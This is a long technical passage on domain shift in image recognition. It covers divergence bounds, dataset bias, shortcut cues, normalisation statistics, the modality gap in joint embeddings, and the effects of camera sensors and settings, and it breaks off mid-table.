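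One problem is that the divergence depends on the two models whose rate of disagreement differs most between source and target data, although the proof needs only h and h*. Another is that λ cannot be calculated without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues concede that with enough labels to estimate λ accurately, there would be no need to adapt a source model.

Estimating the divergence from a finite number of images adds another term,

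4 √[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model class is. Ben-David and colleagues ran their experiments on product reviews, using linear models with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain. With 5,000 reviews and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 9.7. They didn't claim that the bound gave meaningful numbers at that size. They did find that a rough estimate of the divergence rose along with the error on the target, so the theory was at least useful for ranking sources.

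In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) also tested several later bounds on image recognition. All were vacuous, meaning that they guaranteed nothing, and much of the looseness came from the terms for finite samples. The tightest bound they could calculate reweights the source images, which works only if the source and target domains overlap.

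### Telling the domains apart

One can estimate the divergence with a domain classifier, like the one that Cai and colleagues train to find their shared distribution. If it assigns a share e₀ of source images and a share e₁ of target images to the wrong domain, the estimate is

d = 2(1 − e₀ − e₁).

Guessing gives errors that add up to 1, so the estimated divergence is 0, while a perfect classifier gives an estimate of 2. In the example above, a classifier that assigns every blurred image to the target has errors of 0.1 and 0.3, so the estimate is 1.2 and half of it is 0.6, as before. In practice the estimate tends to be too low, because training rarely finds the best classifier. The estimate also comes from single models, whereas the bound uses pairs of models. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the estimate gives a lower limit on the divergence, but a valid bound would need an upper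 limit.

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) trained linear classifiers to identify which of twelve recognition datasets an image came from, using hand-designed image features and 1,000 random training images from each dataset. On new images, the best classifier was right 39% of the time, against about 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising with more training images. Some of this was unsurprising, since some datasets focused on whole scenes and others on single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cropped images of cars from five of the datasets, and the classifier still scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. The car images differed between datasets: Caltech101 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

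*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* repeated the test in 2024 with three much larger collections that were supposed to be more varied: YFCC, from the photo site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, from the wider web. A network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, while guessing would give 33.3%. AlexNet, a network from 2012, reached 77.8%, and a tiny network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

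As a control, the study also used three random samples of YFCC as the "datasets". A network could memorise small training sets perfectly but scored only about 33% on new images. The high scores on the real collections therefore reflect actual differences between them.

It is harder to say which differences the networks use. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the same three collections and trained a new network each time.

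| What the network received | Accuracy at naming the dataset |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in greyscale | 79.2% |
| Object edges only | 71.0% |
| Coarse structure only, in greyscale | 70.4% |
| A one-sentence caption written by another model | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around the objects | 61.9% |
| All the pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour of the image | 48.5% |

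A caption is very unlikely to contain traces of how an image was resized, so the 63.8% result is good evidence that the collections show different things. YFCC has more outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has more digital graphics.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think that most of the accuracy comes from differences in original image size. Typical sizes differ between the collections, and resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on its original size. They fed meaningless computer-generated textures to networks trained on the real images. One network assigned 808 of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, it assigned 510 to CC. Shrinking every image to 112 pixels a side before enlarging it to 224 lowered that network's accuracy on real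 images from 84.2% to 70.9%.

They also grouped the images by content without using dataset labels, based on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. The three groups matched the three datasets only 46.95% of the time. This result seems less convincing to me than the one for textures, because clustering finds the largest differences among images, and photographs usually differ more by subject than by collection. A linear classifier trained on the same features with dataset labels reached 66.9%. Both content and resizing traces help to identify a dataset, but these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

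### Does being distinguishable mean being harmful?

Torralba and Efros found that models transferred badly between datasets. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks images containing the object above those without it. For finding images with cars, the mean was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. But a model trained to find people in the PASCAL dataset scored 20.7 on PASCAL and averaged 27.1 on the other datasets, presumably because some of them were easier.

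A domain classifier may separate two domains perfectly by using a feature that is irrelevant to the task. If every target photograph has a thin white border and no source photograph does, the estimated divergence is at its maximum, but the border does not reduce the accuracy of a recogniser that ignores it. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) likewise criticises the bound because its divergence can reach the maximum even when the new domain should intuitively cause no difficulty.

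The same change of dataset can lower performance much more for one class than for another. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* compared ETH80, a laboratory collection that includes toy cars, with MSRCORID, which contains photographs of real objects. A classifier could tell the two collections apart with almost no confusion. A car model trained on ETH80 had an average precision of 100.0 on ETH80 and 93.5 on MSRCORID, while a cow model trained on ETH80 fell from 91.9 to 4.1.

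Even the cow result depends partly on the pictures without cows. Each dataset supplies its own, and a model may never have learned to reject those from another dataset. When the tests took their pictures without cows from the training dataset instead, the model trained on MSRCORID improved from 9.3 to 51.5 on ETH80. The model trained on ETH80 hardly improved on MSRCORID, from 4.1 to 4.6, so its trouble seems to have been with the cows themselves. Each test set had only 18 cow pictures, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

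An easily detected difference between source and target images is therefore a reason to test the recogniser on labelled target images. Detecting the difference can't replace that test, because the loss of accuracy depends on which features the recogniser uses.

### Fine texture and high spatial frequencies

An image's high spatial frequencies are rapid changes in brightness from one pixel to the next, as in fur, wood grain or sharp edges. Its low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark. Zeng and colleagues separated the two with a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, and kept only the waves above or below a fixed frequency. Models identified the dataset better from the high frequencies alone than from the low frequencies alone (see the table above). Zeng and colleagues also cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled them. This destroys the layout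 of the scene but preserves the texture within each patch, and accuracy stayed close to 82%.

These networks only had to identify which dataset an image came from, and they were trained from scratch on each kind of filtered image. The scores therefore measure how much useful information each frequency band contains, not which band a network relies on when an image contains both.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested whether object recognition networks rely more on texture or shape. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Standard networks of the time usually identified the object by its texture, while people usually identified it by its shape.

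Any step that smooths an image will lower the accuracy of a recogniser like this. Poor focus, strong noise reduction and JPEG compression, which discards high frequencies, can all remove the texture of skin or fur while leaving the outline intact. A person can still recognise the animal, but the network has lost the evidence it was using. Noise and sharpening cause the opposite problem by adding fine detail that the object never had.

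### Stored normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain layers that rescale their internal signals, a technique called batch normalisation. For a signal a, such a layer calculates

z = (a − μ) / σ

and then applies a learned scale and offset. During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that signal over the current batch of images. The layer also keeps running averages of both, and after training it normally uses these stored values for every new image. This works well as long as new images produce signals with about the same mean and spread.

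Suppose one signal responds to edges, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on the training images. Fog then halves the contrast, so the mean falls to 5 and the standard deviation to 2. With the stored values, the rescaled signal has a mean of −1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Many networks then replace all negative numbers with zero. If the signal has a bell-shaped distribution and the learned offset is zero, about half of its values stay positive on clear images, but only about 0.6% do in fog. The edges are still there, and the relative differences between strong and weak edges are the same as before, but most values become zero because the layer still subtracts the old mean of 10 instead of the new mean of 5.

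Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested the obvious remedy in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. They recalculated μ and σ from unlabelled corrupted images without changing the learned weights of a standard network, ResNet-50. The network's average error on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather and compression, fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, where 100% is AlexNet's error. Outdated statistics therefore caused a fair part of the damage, though well over half of the error remained.

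Recalculating the statistics works less well when the mix of classes changes along with the image quality. If a wildlife camera records mostly deer by day and mostly empty grass at night, recalculating at night may remove some of the difference between deer and grass. Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. It calculates statistics from each image separately, so these networks have no stored averages to go out of date and don't lose accuracy in this way.

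### Backgrounds and other shortcut cues

A shortcut cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training images but has no lasting connection to it. The colour grading of the milling-tool catalogue was probably one. Backgrounds are the most familiar kind, and they can reveal the label even when they look empty. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that cut a small, apparently blank piece of background from every picture in several object datasets. Classifiers given only these pieces did better than chance on every dataset, and the effect was strongest in collections photographed under controlled conditions. Perhaps the lighting or camera settings had drifted between objects. The experiment shows that the backgrounds contained a usable cue, but it doesn't measure how much a network given the whole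 picture would depend on it.

A model can also use traces of how an image was processed as a shortcut. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 pretrained networks that turn images into lists of features. A simple classifier given only those features could often identify which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had gone through. With features from models trained on pairs of images and text, such as CLIP, the classifier's accuracy could exceed 80%, compared with about 17% for guessing.

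To find out whether these traces affect object recognition, Ramos and colleagues labelled each test image according to the most similar training images. When they processed all the training images in one way and the test image in another, accuracy usually fell only slightly. For the sensitive models, it fell much further when the test image's processing matched the training images of every class except the correct one. The classifier then tended to pick images with matching compression instead of matching objects. When the processing matched the correct class instead, it helped the classifier.

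A similar effect appeared with cameras in a test on 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene through a recent smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a model had to find the other among many distractors. One model found it nearly every time when the distractors came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the given photograph. Image-text models were the most affected, so training on huge web collections had not removed the problem. Models trained with heavy random cropping and colour changes were less sensitive, and adding such changes to an image-text model's training reduced the traces in its features.

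A standard robustness test processes every test image in the same way, which did little harm here. A recogniser could therefore pass that test and still fail in a hospital that scans its sickest patients on a different machine from the others.

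## Different signals: sound, depth and infrared against ordinary images

The explanations so far assume that a recogniser can accept the target recording as input. A network for colour pictures takes three grids of numbers, but one second of sound, sampled 16,000 times, is a single row of 16,000 numbers. The network cannot run on that row as it stands, so its accuracy on sound is undefined.

In a modality shift, the source and target record different physical quantities, as when a camera is replaced by a microphone. This differs in kind from a change of lens or compression because the two sets of inputs may have no space in common. Knowing that P(X) ≠ Q(X) is of very little use when one X is a picture and the other a waveform. To compare them, we have to choose two maps into a shared space, φ_S for the source and φ_T for the target, and then compare the distribution of φ_S(X) under P with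 that of φ_T(X) under Q.

The divergence from the previous section depends on the maps φ_S and φ_T, and can be anywhere from 0 to 2 for the same recordings. If both maps turn every recording into zero, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is 0, but the zeros contain no information about the label. If φ_S turns every picture into 1 and φ_T turns every sound into −1, a domain classifier can separate them perfectly and the divergence is 2. A useful pair of maps puts recordings with the same label close together, and engineers usually have to learn such maps from examples.

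Giving a depth map the same dimensions as a colour image doesn't solve the problem either. A depth map has one number per pixel, which a programmer can copy into three channels to fit a colour network. The network then returns a label without an error message, even though a value of 200 stands for a distance instead of a brightness.

### Is this a domain shift at all?

One objection is that going from pictures to sounds is a transfer between tasks. Csurka's survey, *Domain Adaptation for Visual Applications* (2017), defines a domain as a feature space with a distribution over it, and a task as a set of labels together with P(Y|X). Transfer is homogeneous if source and target share a feature space and heterogeneous if they don't. Domain adaptation, in the strict sense, requires the same task for source and target. But P(Y|X) for pictures and P(Y|X) for sounds have different inputs, so on this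 reading every change of signal also changes the task.

The survey relaxes the requirement to a shared set of labels, because identical conditional distributions are rare in practice. A better reason to keep the term is that the label describes the scene. A camera and a microphone in the same kitchen record the same person cutting the same onion, so P(Y|S) stays fixed while the measurement m changes. If the microphone is instead used to check whether the kitchen is too loud, the labels change and this is a new task.

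The objection also has a practical side, which is harder to answer. The performance loss from a shift was defined as A(target, target) − A(source, target), and for sound and pictures the second term is undefined until someone builds a map from sounds to the network's inputs. Different maps give different losses, so the objection is largely right here, because any measured loss depends on both the shift and the map. The objection is much weaker for depth and infrared pictures, because a colour network accepts them after a trivial conversion and anyone can measure how well it does.

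### What each signal keeps

Of these signals, sound has the least in common with ordinary images. A microphone picks up events and materials, such as a knife on a board or an engine hidden from the camera by a wall. It records no colour and very little shape, and it misses silent objects such as a cup on a shelf. Many activities are silent too. In *Audio-Adaptive Activity Recognition Across Video Domains*, Zhang, Doughty and colleagues (2022) counted only 13 activities with a characteristic sound among the 157 in CharadesEgo, a collection of everyday videos.

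A depth map keeps shape, layout and real size, so it can distinguish a toy car from a real one more reliably than a photograph can. It loses colour, print and flat texture, so a poster becomes indistinguishable from the wall behind it. This loss is a problem for recognisers that rely on texture, as the standard networks tested by Geirhos and colleagues did.

A thermal camera records the heat that objects emit, so it shows the outline of a warm person even in complete darkness, but little texture. Contrast depends on temperature, so a person in front of a wall at skin temperature nearly disappears. Near-infrared cameras, used for night-time surveillance, record reflected light as ordinary cameras do, so their images keep shapes, shadows and much of the texture, but not colour.

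In *Cross-Modal Knowledge Transfer Without Task-Relevant Source Data*, Ahmed, Lohit and colleagues (2022) measured two of these shifts with networks that sort pictures into six kinds of scene. They ran each network unchanged on the new signal, then adapted it with SHOT, an existing method that keeps the final classification layer fixed and retrains the rest on unlabelled pictures from the new signal. SHOT trains the network to make confident predictions while spreading them over all the classes, and it uses the network's own provisional labels as training targets.

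| Source and target | Unchanged | After SHOT |
|---|---|---|
| Colour to near infrared | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Near infrared to colour | 65.2% | 92.2% |
| Colour to depth | 26.9% | 41.4% |

Guessing would give about 17% accuracy. The second row is the most informative because accuracy rose by 27 points without new labels. Retraining cannot add anything to the colour pictures, so most of the initial loss in accuracy came from the network's inability to use information the pictures already contained.

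The 41.4% for depth could reflect either information missing from the depth images or poor transfer from ordinary images. The scenes also differ, since the infrared set includes mountains, water and streets, while the depth set has only rooms, which are probably harder to tell apart. The infrared set has only 204 pictures for the six scenes, so each of its figures is uncertain by about five points.

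### Depth against another colour camera

Ahmed and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison on SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor scenes that four depth-sensing cameras recorded in colour and depth at once. For each camera, they trained a network to recognise 17 kinds of room from its colour pictures. They then used SHOT to adapt each network separately to depth pictures from the same camera and to colour pictures from the other three.

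| Camera used for training | To its own depth pictures | To the others' colour pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinect v1 | 16.7% | 24.5% | 7.8 |
| Kinect v2 | 29.4% | 39.6% | 10.2 |
| RealSense | 27.4% | 29.7% | 2.3 |
| Xtion | 13.2% | 43.1% | 29.9 |
| Average | 21.7% | 34.2% | 12.5 |

The depth pictures show the same scenes as the colour pictures used for training, from the same position and with the same mix of room types, whereas pictures from another camera show different rooms in a different mix. Despite this advantage, accuracy was lower on depth than on colour pictures from another camera, for all four cameras.

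The size of the difference is much less certain. More than half of it comes from the Xtion, and the average over the other three cameras is 6.8 points. Xtion depth pictures were difficult whichever camera supplied the training data (accuracy on them averaged 11.3%), so the cause may be something about those pictures. The two columns also use different test pictures. The study gives no accuracy for a network trained on labelled depth, so part of the 12.5 points may be due to rooms being harder to recognise from depth.

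The labels are also a problem, since one of the 17 room types is "idk", presumably for rooms that the annotators couldn't name. The experiment supports the claim that, in this collection, a new signal reduces performance more than a new camera does, but 12.5 points is a poor estimate of how much larger the reduction would be elsewhere.

### A learned transform between feature spaces

Kulis, Saenko and Darrell proposed one of the earlier ways across in *What You Saw Is Not What You Get* (2011). Each source picture becomes a list of features x, and each target recording a list y, which may have another length. Their similarity is

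sim(x, y) = xᵀ W y,

where W is a table of learned numbers with one row per source feature and one column per target feature. With 800 source features and 600 target features, W is 800 by 600 and need not be square. The product Wy turns the target's 600 numbers into 800, and the rest is an ordinary dot product.

For example, suppose the picture features are "fur" and "wheels", and the sound features are "barking", "engine noise" and "music". Let W have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A recording of a dog with some music behind it has features y = (1, 0, 0.5), so Wy = (1, 0). The recording's similarity is 1 to a picture with fur and 0 to a picture with wheels, and the music has no effect.

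The method learns W from labelled examples in both domains. The similarity must be above one threshold for pairs with the same label and below another for pairs with different labels, while a penalty keeps the entries of W small. The earlier method of Saenko and colleagues measured the distance between x and y from their difference, x − y, which is undefined if the two lists have different lengths. It also treated both domains alike. The newer transform is asymmetric, so it can change the target features without changing the source features.

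An 800 by 600 table W has 480,000 entries, which is a lot to learn from a few labelled examples, so the penalty on W has to make up for the shortage of data. A linear W can also only reweight and mix features that have already been extracted. Kulis and colleagues use kernel functions to allow nonlinear transforms, but if the sound features don't capture barking, no W can recover it.

### Imitation on paired recordings

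Paired recordings make it possible to do without labels. Gupta, Hoffman and Malik, in *Cross Modal Distillation for Supervision Transfer* (2016), started with a trained colour network f, the teacher, and a depth camera that records both signals at once. They kept f fixed and trained a second network g on the depth pictures to reproduce the teacher's intermediate features, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − g(yᵢ)‖²,

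where xᵢ and yᵢ are the colour and depth pictures of the same scene. Nobody has to say what the scene contains.

SoundNet (Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba, 2016) uses the same idea for sound. The teachers are networks that recognise objects and places in the frames of about two million unlabelled videos. The sound network receives only the soundtrack and learns to reproduce the teachers' output probabilities.

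The squared error is smallest when the output for a given y is the average of f(x) over all scenes that would produce that y. If a certain rumble comes from a bus half the time and from a lorry the other half, the sound network learns an equal mixture of the two, and more training videos won't change that. The network also copies the teacher's mistakes.

Paired colour and depth pictures of the right classes can be hard to get, for instance when the original colour pictures are private. Ahmed and colleagues designed SOCKET for this case. It adds two loss terms to SHOT. One trains the depth network to match the colour network's features on paired pictures of unrelated scenes. The other pulls the means and variances of the depth features towards those stored in the colour network's batch normalisation layers.

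With the first Kinect, accuracy on depth images rose from 16.7% without pairs to 20.3% with 20 pairs from each of six unrelated room types, and to 25.0% with 60 from each. In one test with the second Kinect, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.6% with the stored statistics alone, to 34.9% with the pairs alone, and to 36.3% with both. Averaged over the four cameras, SOCKET reached 28.2% on depth images from the same camera, compared with 21.7% for SHOT. Part of this gain may be luck, because Ahmed and colleagues tried several strengths for the two terms and reported the best results.

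### Joint embeddings and the modality gap

A joint embedding places several kinds of data in one space, with a separate network, or encoder, for each. ImageBind (Girdhar and colleagues, 2023) has encoders for pictures, text, sound, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Every training pair includes a picture or video, so sound and depth are never paired with each other, but they become comparable because both are matched to pictures.

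Training usually relies on a contrastive loss. In a batch of N pairs, let a_ij be the cosine similarity between picture i and text (or sound) j. The loss is low when the correct partner has a high probability,

P_i = exp(a_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(a_ij/τ),

where the temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. One would expect a picture and its caption to end up at almost the same point. Instead, the pictures usually form one cluster and the captions another, and a simple linear classifier can tell them apart. This separation is the modality gap.

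The loss can be close to zero even when a picture and its caption are far apart. Suppose a picture has similarity 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to all others. At temperature τ = 0.01, the value that the image-text model CLIP reaches in training, each wrong caption counts e⁻²⁰ times as much as the right one, or about two billionths. The loss is then close to zero, so training does little to raise 0.3 towards 1. At τ = 0.7, a wrong caption still counts about three quarters as much, so training continues to pull the pair together.

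Researchers disagree about how the gap arises. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists earlier explanations that attribute the gap to random starting weights, the loss itself, mismatched pairs, insufficient training, and captions that carry less information than pictures. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) observe that untrained encoders already put pictures and texts in two tight, distant clusters. They prove that, from such a start, training first flattens each cluster along the line between them. Under a further condition, which held approximately late in their simulations, training then changes nothing along that line, so it aligns the pairs in every other direction and the gap remains.

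However, a modality gap can form without separate starting clusters. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave both encoders the same starting weights and altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The embeddings overlapped at first. At a temperature of τ = 0.01, they separated almost immediately, and a linear classifier could then always identify which encoder had produced an embedding. At temperatures above about 0.09, the classifier did no better than chance.

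One explanation is that some pairs always remain wrongly matched, and a low temperature makes each error add a lot to the loss. Training can reduce the loss by pulling all the similarities towards their mean, which moves one cluster away from the other. A gap can therefore appear even without a difference in signal.

*CAFe* (2025) reports a gap between the picture and text embeddings of LLaVA-OV, a single model that produced both, so a gap can arise without two encoders. Its evidence is a two-dimensional plot of 250 pairs from each dataset, which is weaker than a measured distance.

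### Does closing the gap help?

Mager and colleagues retrained CLIP on captioned photographs in several ways that shrink the gap. One method, xNCE, sometimes swaps pictures and captions when it builds the mismatched pairs, so that keeping the two clusters apart no longer lowers the loss. They then tested each model on ImageNet without further training, labelling each picture with the class name whose text embedding was closest to the picture's.

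| Training | Distance between clusters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.88 | 51.9% |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 46.3% |
| Extra terms that pull pairs together | 0.12 | 43.6% |
| High temperature (0.7) | 0.02 | 15.5% |

Two of the models have the same gap but differ in accuracy by more than ten points, so the size of the gap evidently doesn't determine it. The small gain at 1% may not come from the smaller gap either, because Mager and colleagues tried several starting temperatures for xNCE and used 0.02, but started the standard loss at 0.01.

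A small gap works better for other uses. A linear classifier trained to name the objects in a picture from its embedding had a mean average precision of 70.5 with the high-temperature model, against 18.2 with the standard one. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also links a smaller gap to embeddings that cluster better by class. Raising the temperature seems to spread the classes apart but blur the fine distinctions needed to match a picture to one caption.

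It is also possible to close the gap after training. Chowers and colleagues add one vector v to every text embedding, chosen at right angles to all the differences between texts. The squared distance from a picture y to a text x then becomes

‖y − x − v‖² = ‖y − x‖² − 2v·(y − x) + ‖v‖².

Since v·x is the same for every text, all the distances from y change by the same amount and the nearest text stays the nearest. Accuracy on clean inputs did not change in the experiments, as the algebra predicts, but the models became more stable when noise, rounding or rephrasing altered the embeddings. Earlier work shifted the embeddings without making v exactly perpendicular in this way, which may be why, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, some of it found worse performance. None of these tests used a new camera or a new signal, so they provide little evidence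 about robustness to natural shifts.

The gap between modalities matters most when somebody trains a classifier on one signal's embeddings and uses it on another's. Suppose the classifier gives an embedding z the score w_k·z for class k, and sound embeddings equal picture embeddings plus a constant vector g. Switching from pictures to sound then changes the score for class k by w_k·g. This change is the same for every recording but differs between classes, so it biases the classifier toward some classes. Subtracting each signal's mean embedding removes g without any labels, provided the pictures and the recordings have about the same mix of content.

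### A spectrogram in an image network

A spectrogram is a picture of sound. To make one, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and calculates how much energy each contains at each frequency. With 25-millisecond windows starting every 10 milliseconds and 128 frequency bands, a second of sound becomes a grid of 98 by 128 numbers. A program can then resize the grid and copy it into three channels for an image network. ImageBind processes sound this way.

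Source and target now share a space, so P(X) and Q(X) are directly comparable. The shift is still one of modality, because the spectrogram of a barking dog requires a microphone, and no software could calculate it from a camera's raw file. But going from the waveform to the spectrogram of the same recording is a processing shift.

Spectrograms share a format with photographs but differ from them in several ways. A cat moved upwards in a photograph is still a cat, but moving a sound upwards in a spectrogram raises its pitch and can make a man's voice sound like a child's. Many training programs mirror photographs at random, which is usually harmless, but mirroring a spectrogram reverses the sound in time. Objects in a photograph hide what is behind them, while simultaneous sounds add together in the same cells of a spectrogram.

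A network trained only on photographs will return more or less arbitrary object names for spectrograms. Its weights can still be a good starting point for training on labelled sounds, as Gong, Chung and Glass found with their Audio Spectrogram Transformer (2021). This may be because detectors for edges and repeated stripes are useful in both kinds of picture. The result is evidence that features transfer after retraining, which doesn't help a recogniser that has to work on the new signal without labels.

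### When the picture changes and the sound does not

Zhang and colleagues built ActorShift, a dataset in which the actors change from people to animals. The source has 1,305 videos of people doing seven activities, such as sleeping, eating and opening a door. The target has 200 videos of animals doing the same activities. A sleeping dog looks very different from a sleeping person, but the two may make similar sounds, such as snoring.

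Both domains have pictures and sound, so this isn't a modality shift. The scenes have changed, and this affects the video and the sound differently. If x_v is the video and x_a the sound of a scene s, a change in s can greatly alter the distribution of x_v while barely altering that of x_a.

The most direct comparison of sound and video used EPIC-Kitchens, with eight activities filmed by three people in three kitchens. Two networks, one for sound and one for video, had to name activities that were not happening in a clip. In the kitchen used for training, the sound network had a true-negative rate of 96.1% and the video network 97.2%. In a new kitchen, the sound network's rate was 95.6%, while the video network's fell to 86.7%. If these rates give the share of "absent" answers that were right, the video network's result in the new kitchen was slightly below chance, because picking one of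 the eight activities at random would be right 87.5% of the time.

Sound is stable but less accurate than video. At naming the activity in a new kitchen, sound alone scored 42.3%, video alone 48.0%, and the average of their predictions 47.2%. Sound is better for ruling activities out. If there is no sound of running water, nobody is washing up, even when the sink is in view. Zhang and colleagues took the three activities that the sound network ranked least likely in each unlabelled clip and trained the video network to give them low probabilities. At this stage of their system, accuracy reached 55.7%, compared with 47.6% when they used the sound network's top prediction as the label.

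The full system, which also combines sound and video in its final prediction, scored 59.2%. That is 11.2 points above a plain video network, but that network had no training on clips from the new kitchen. A version that adapted using only video scored 51.8%, so sound accounts for about 7.4 points. A version trained with sound but tested without it scored 51.2%, no better than the video-only version. The advantage seems to come more from having sound during testing than from using it to train the video network.

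Sound can shift too. Zhang and colleagues left out animal videos with added music, which would have greatly changed the sound. On EPIC-Kitchens, their system maintained its accuracy with up to about 10% irrelevant sound from other clips. All the models they tested on ActorShift had trouble with activities such as drinking and running, where animals both sound and look different from people.

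## Different cameras, same objects

Two cameras pointed at the same mug can produce pictures different enough to change a recogniser's answer. This is a sensor shift, whether the difference comes from a new device or new settings on the old one. Both cameras still record visible light, whereas a camera and a microphone record different physical quantities. A network trained on one camera's pictures can process the other's without conversion, so the loss of accuracy can be measured directly.

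### What the lens and the sensor do to a picture

Exposure time, aperture and gain all affect brightness, but each has its own side effect. The number of photons n that one grid point of the sensor collects is roughly

n = k · B · t / N²,

where B is the brightness of the scene, t is the exposure time, N is the f-number (the focal length divided by the width of the lens opening) and k is a constant that depends on the sensor. The camera then multiplies the reading by a gain g, which photographers set as ISO, and stores

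v = min(v_max, g · (n + e)),

where e is random noise and v_max is the brightest value available.

A longer exposure time collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture also collects more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. Higher gain brightens the picture without collecting extra light, so it brightens the noise too. Some of that noise comes from the light itself, because photons arrive at random and a count of n typically varies by about √n. A count of 1,600 therefore varies by about 40, or 2.5%, and a count of 100 by about 10, or 10%. A photographer who cuts the exposure time by a factor of 16 and raises the gain by the same factor gets an equally bright picture with at least four times as much noise relative to the signal.

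Every reading above v_max becomes the same white, so no software can recover the print on an overexposed label. In the dark parts of an underexposed picture, the signal may be smaller than the noise.

The remaining differences come from the hardware. Poor optics soften edges, bend straight lines and leave coloured fringes around objects. A sensor with fewer pixels can miss small print. Colour response varies with the sensor's colour filters. Software can correct most of these differences, but if two fabrics give identical readings in one camera, it cannot distinguish them by colour from that camera's image, even if their readings differ in another camera.

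### The Office collection

The 2010 Office collection was an early attempt to measure how much a change of camera harms object recognition. According to its web page, *Domain Adaptation for Object recognition*, it has 4,652 images in 31 categories, such as mugs, staplers and keyboards. The Amazon pictures show products under studio lighting, mostly from one standard viewpoint. The DSLR pictures show five objects per category in a real office, at 4288 by 2848 pixels and with little noise. The webcam pictures show the same objects at 640 by 480 pixels, with obvious noise and poor colour balance.

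Saenko and colleagues began with an extreme example, in which recognisers trained on one kind of picture had to label a very different kind, as when a robot trained on web pictures looks around a real room. The accuracy of a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes, fell from 54% to 20%. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour method, which compares each picture with the training examples, fell from 61% to 19%. Guessing would give about 3%.

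These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the camera, because going from the shop pictures to either camera also changes the objects, lighting, background and viewpoint. Buying a better webcam because of them would probably help little. The DSLR and webcam pictures allow a much cleaner comparison because they show the same objects in the same kind of surroundings. They are still not matched shots, since there are 423 DSLR pictures and 795 webcam pictures.

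Saenko and colleagues tested three pairs with a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, using eight labelled pictures per class from a camera or 20 from the shop.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on the training source | Accuracy on the test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSLR | Webcam | 31% | 25% |
| Webcam | DSLR | 34% | 14% |
| Shop | Webcam | 33% | 3% |

The two camera rows also give the score for training and testing on the same camera, which is needed for a fair comparison. A classifier trained and tested on webcam pictures scored 34%, 9 points higher than the one trained on DSLR pictures and tested on webcam pictures. In the other direction, the shift lowered the score by 17 points. The classifier trained on shop pictures was no better than guessing.

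The exact sizes of these losses are not very reliable. With three labelled webcam pictures per class and no other training data, the same classifier scored 23% in one experiment and 43% in another. Saenko and colleagues first converted every picture to greyscale and resized it to a common width, so colour response did not contribute to the losses, and the DSLR's extra resolution probably contributed only a little.

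Later networks made the camera pair almost trivial. *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks* (Long, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) gives baseline figures for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on all the labelled pictures from one source, without adaptation to the other. The network scored about 97% from DSLR to webcam and 99% from webcam to DSLR, but only about 68% from shop to webcam. Most of the remaining difficulty in Office therefore comes from the objects and their surroundings. The camera pair is also an easy test of its kind, because both cameras photographed the same objects, such as the same five staplers.

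### One camera, many settings

Baek and colleagues isolated the effect of camera settings in ImageNet-ES by photographing 2,000 pictures on a screen, with the lamps on and off. Under each lighting condition, they photographed the 1,000 test pictures with 27 combinations of three ISO values, three exposure times and three apertures, and the other 1,000 with 64 combinations. They also took five automatic exposures of every picture under each condition, for a total of 202,000 images.

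The brightest of the 27 combinations of settings (ISO 16,000, a quarter of a second, f/5) is about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest (ISO 250, 1/1000 of a second, f/16), according to the formula above. With a range this wide, some of the pictures are bound to be almost black or almost white.

| Model | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
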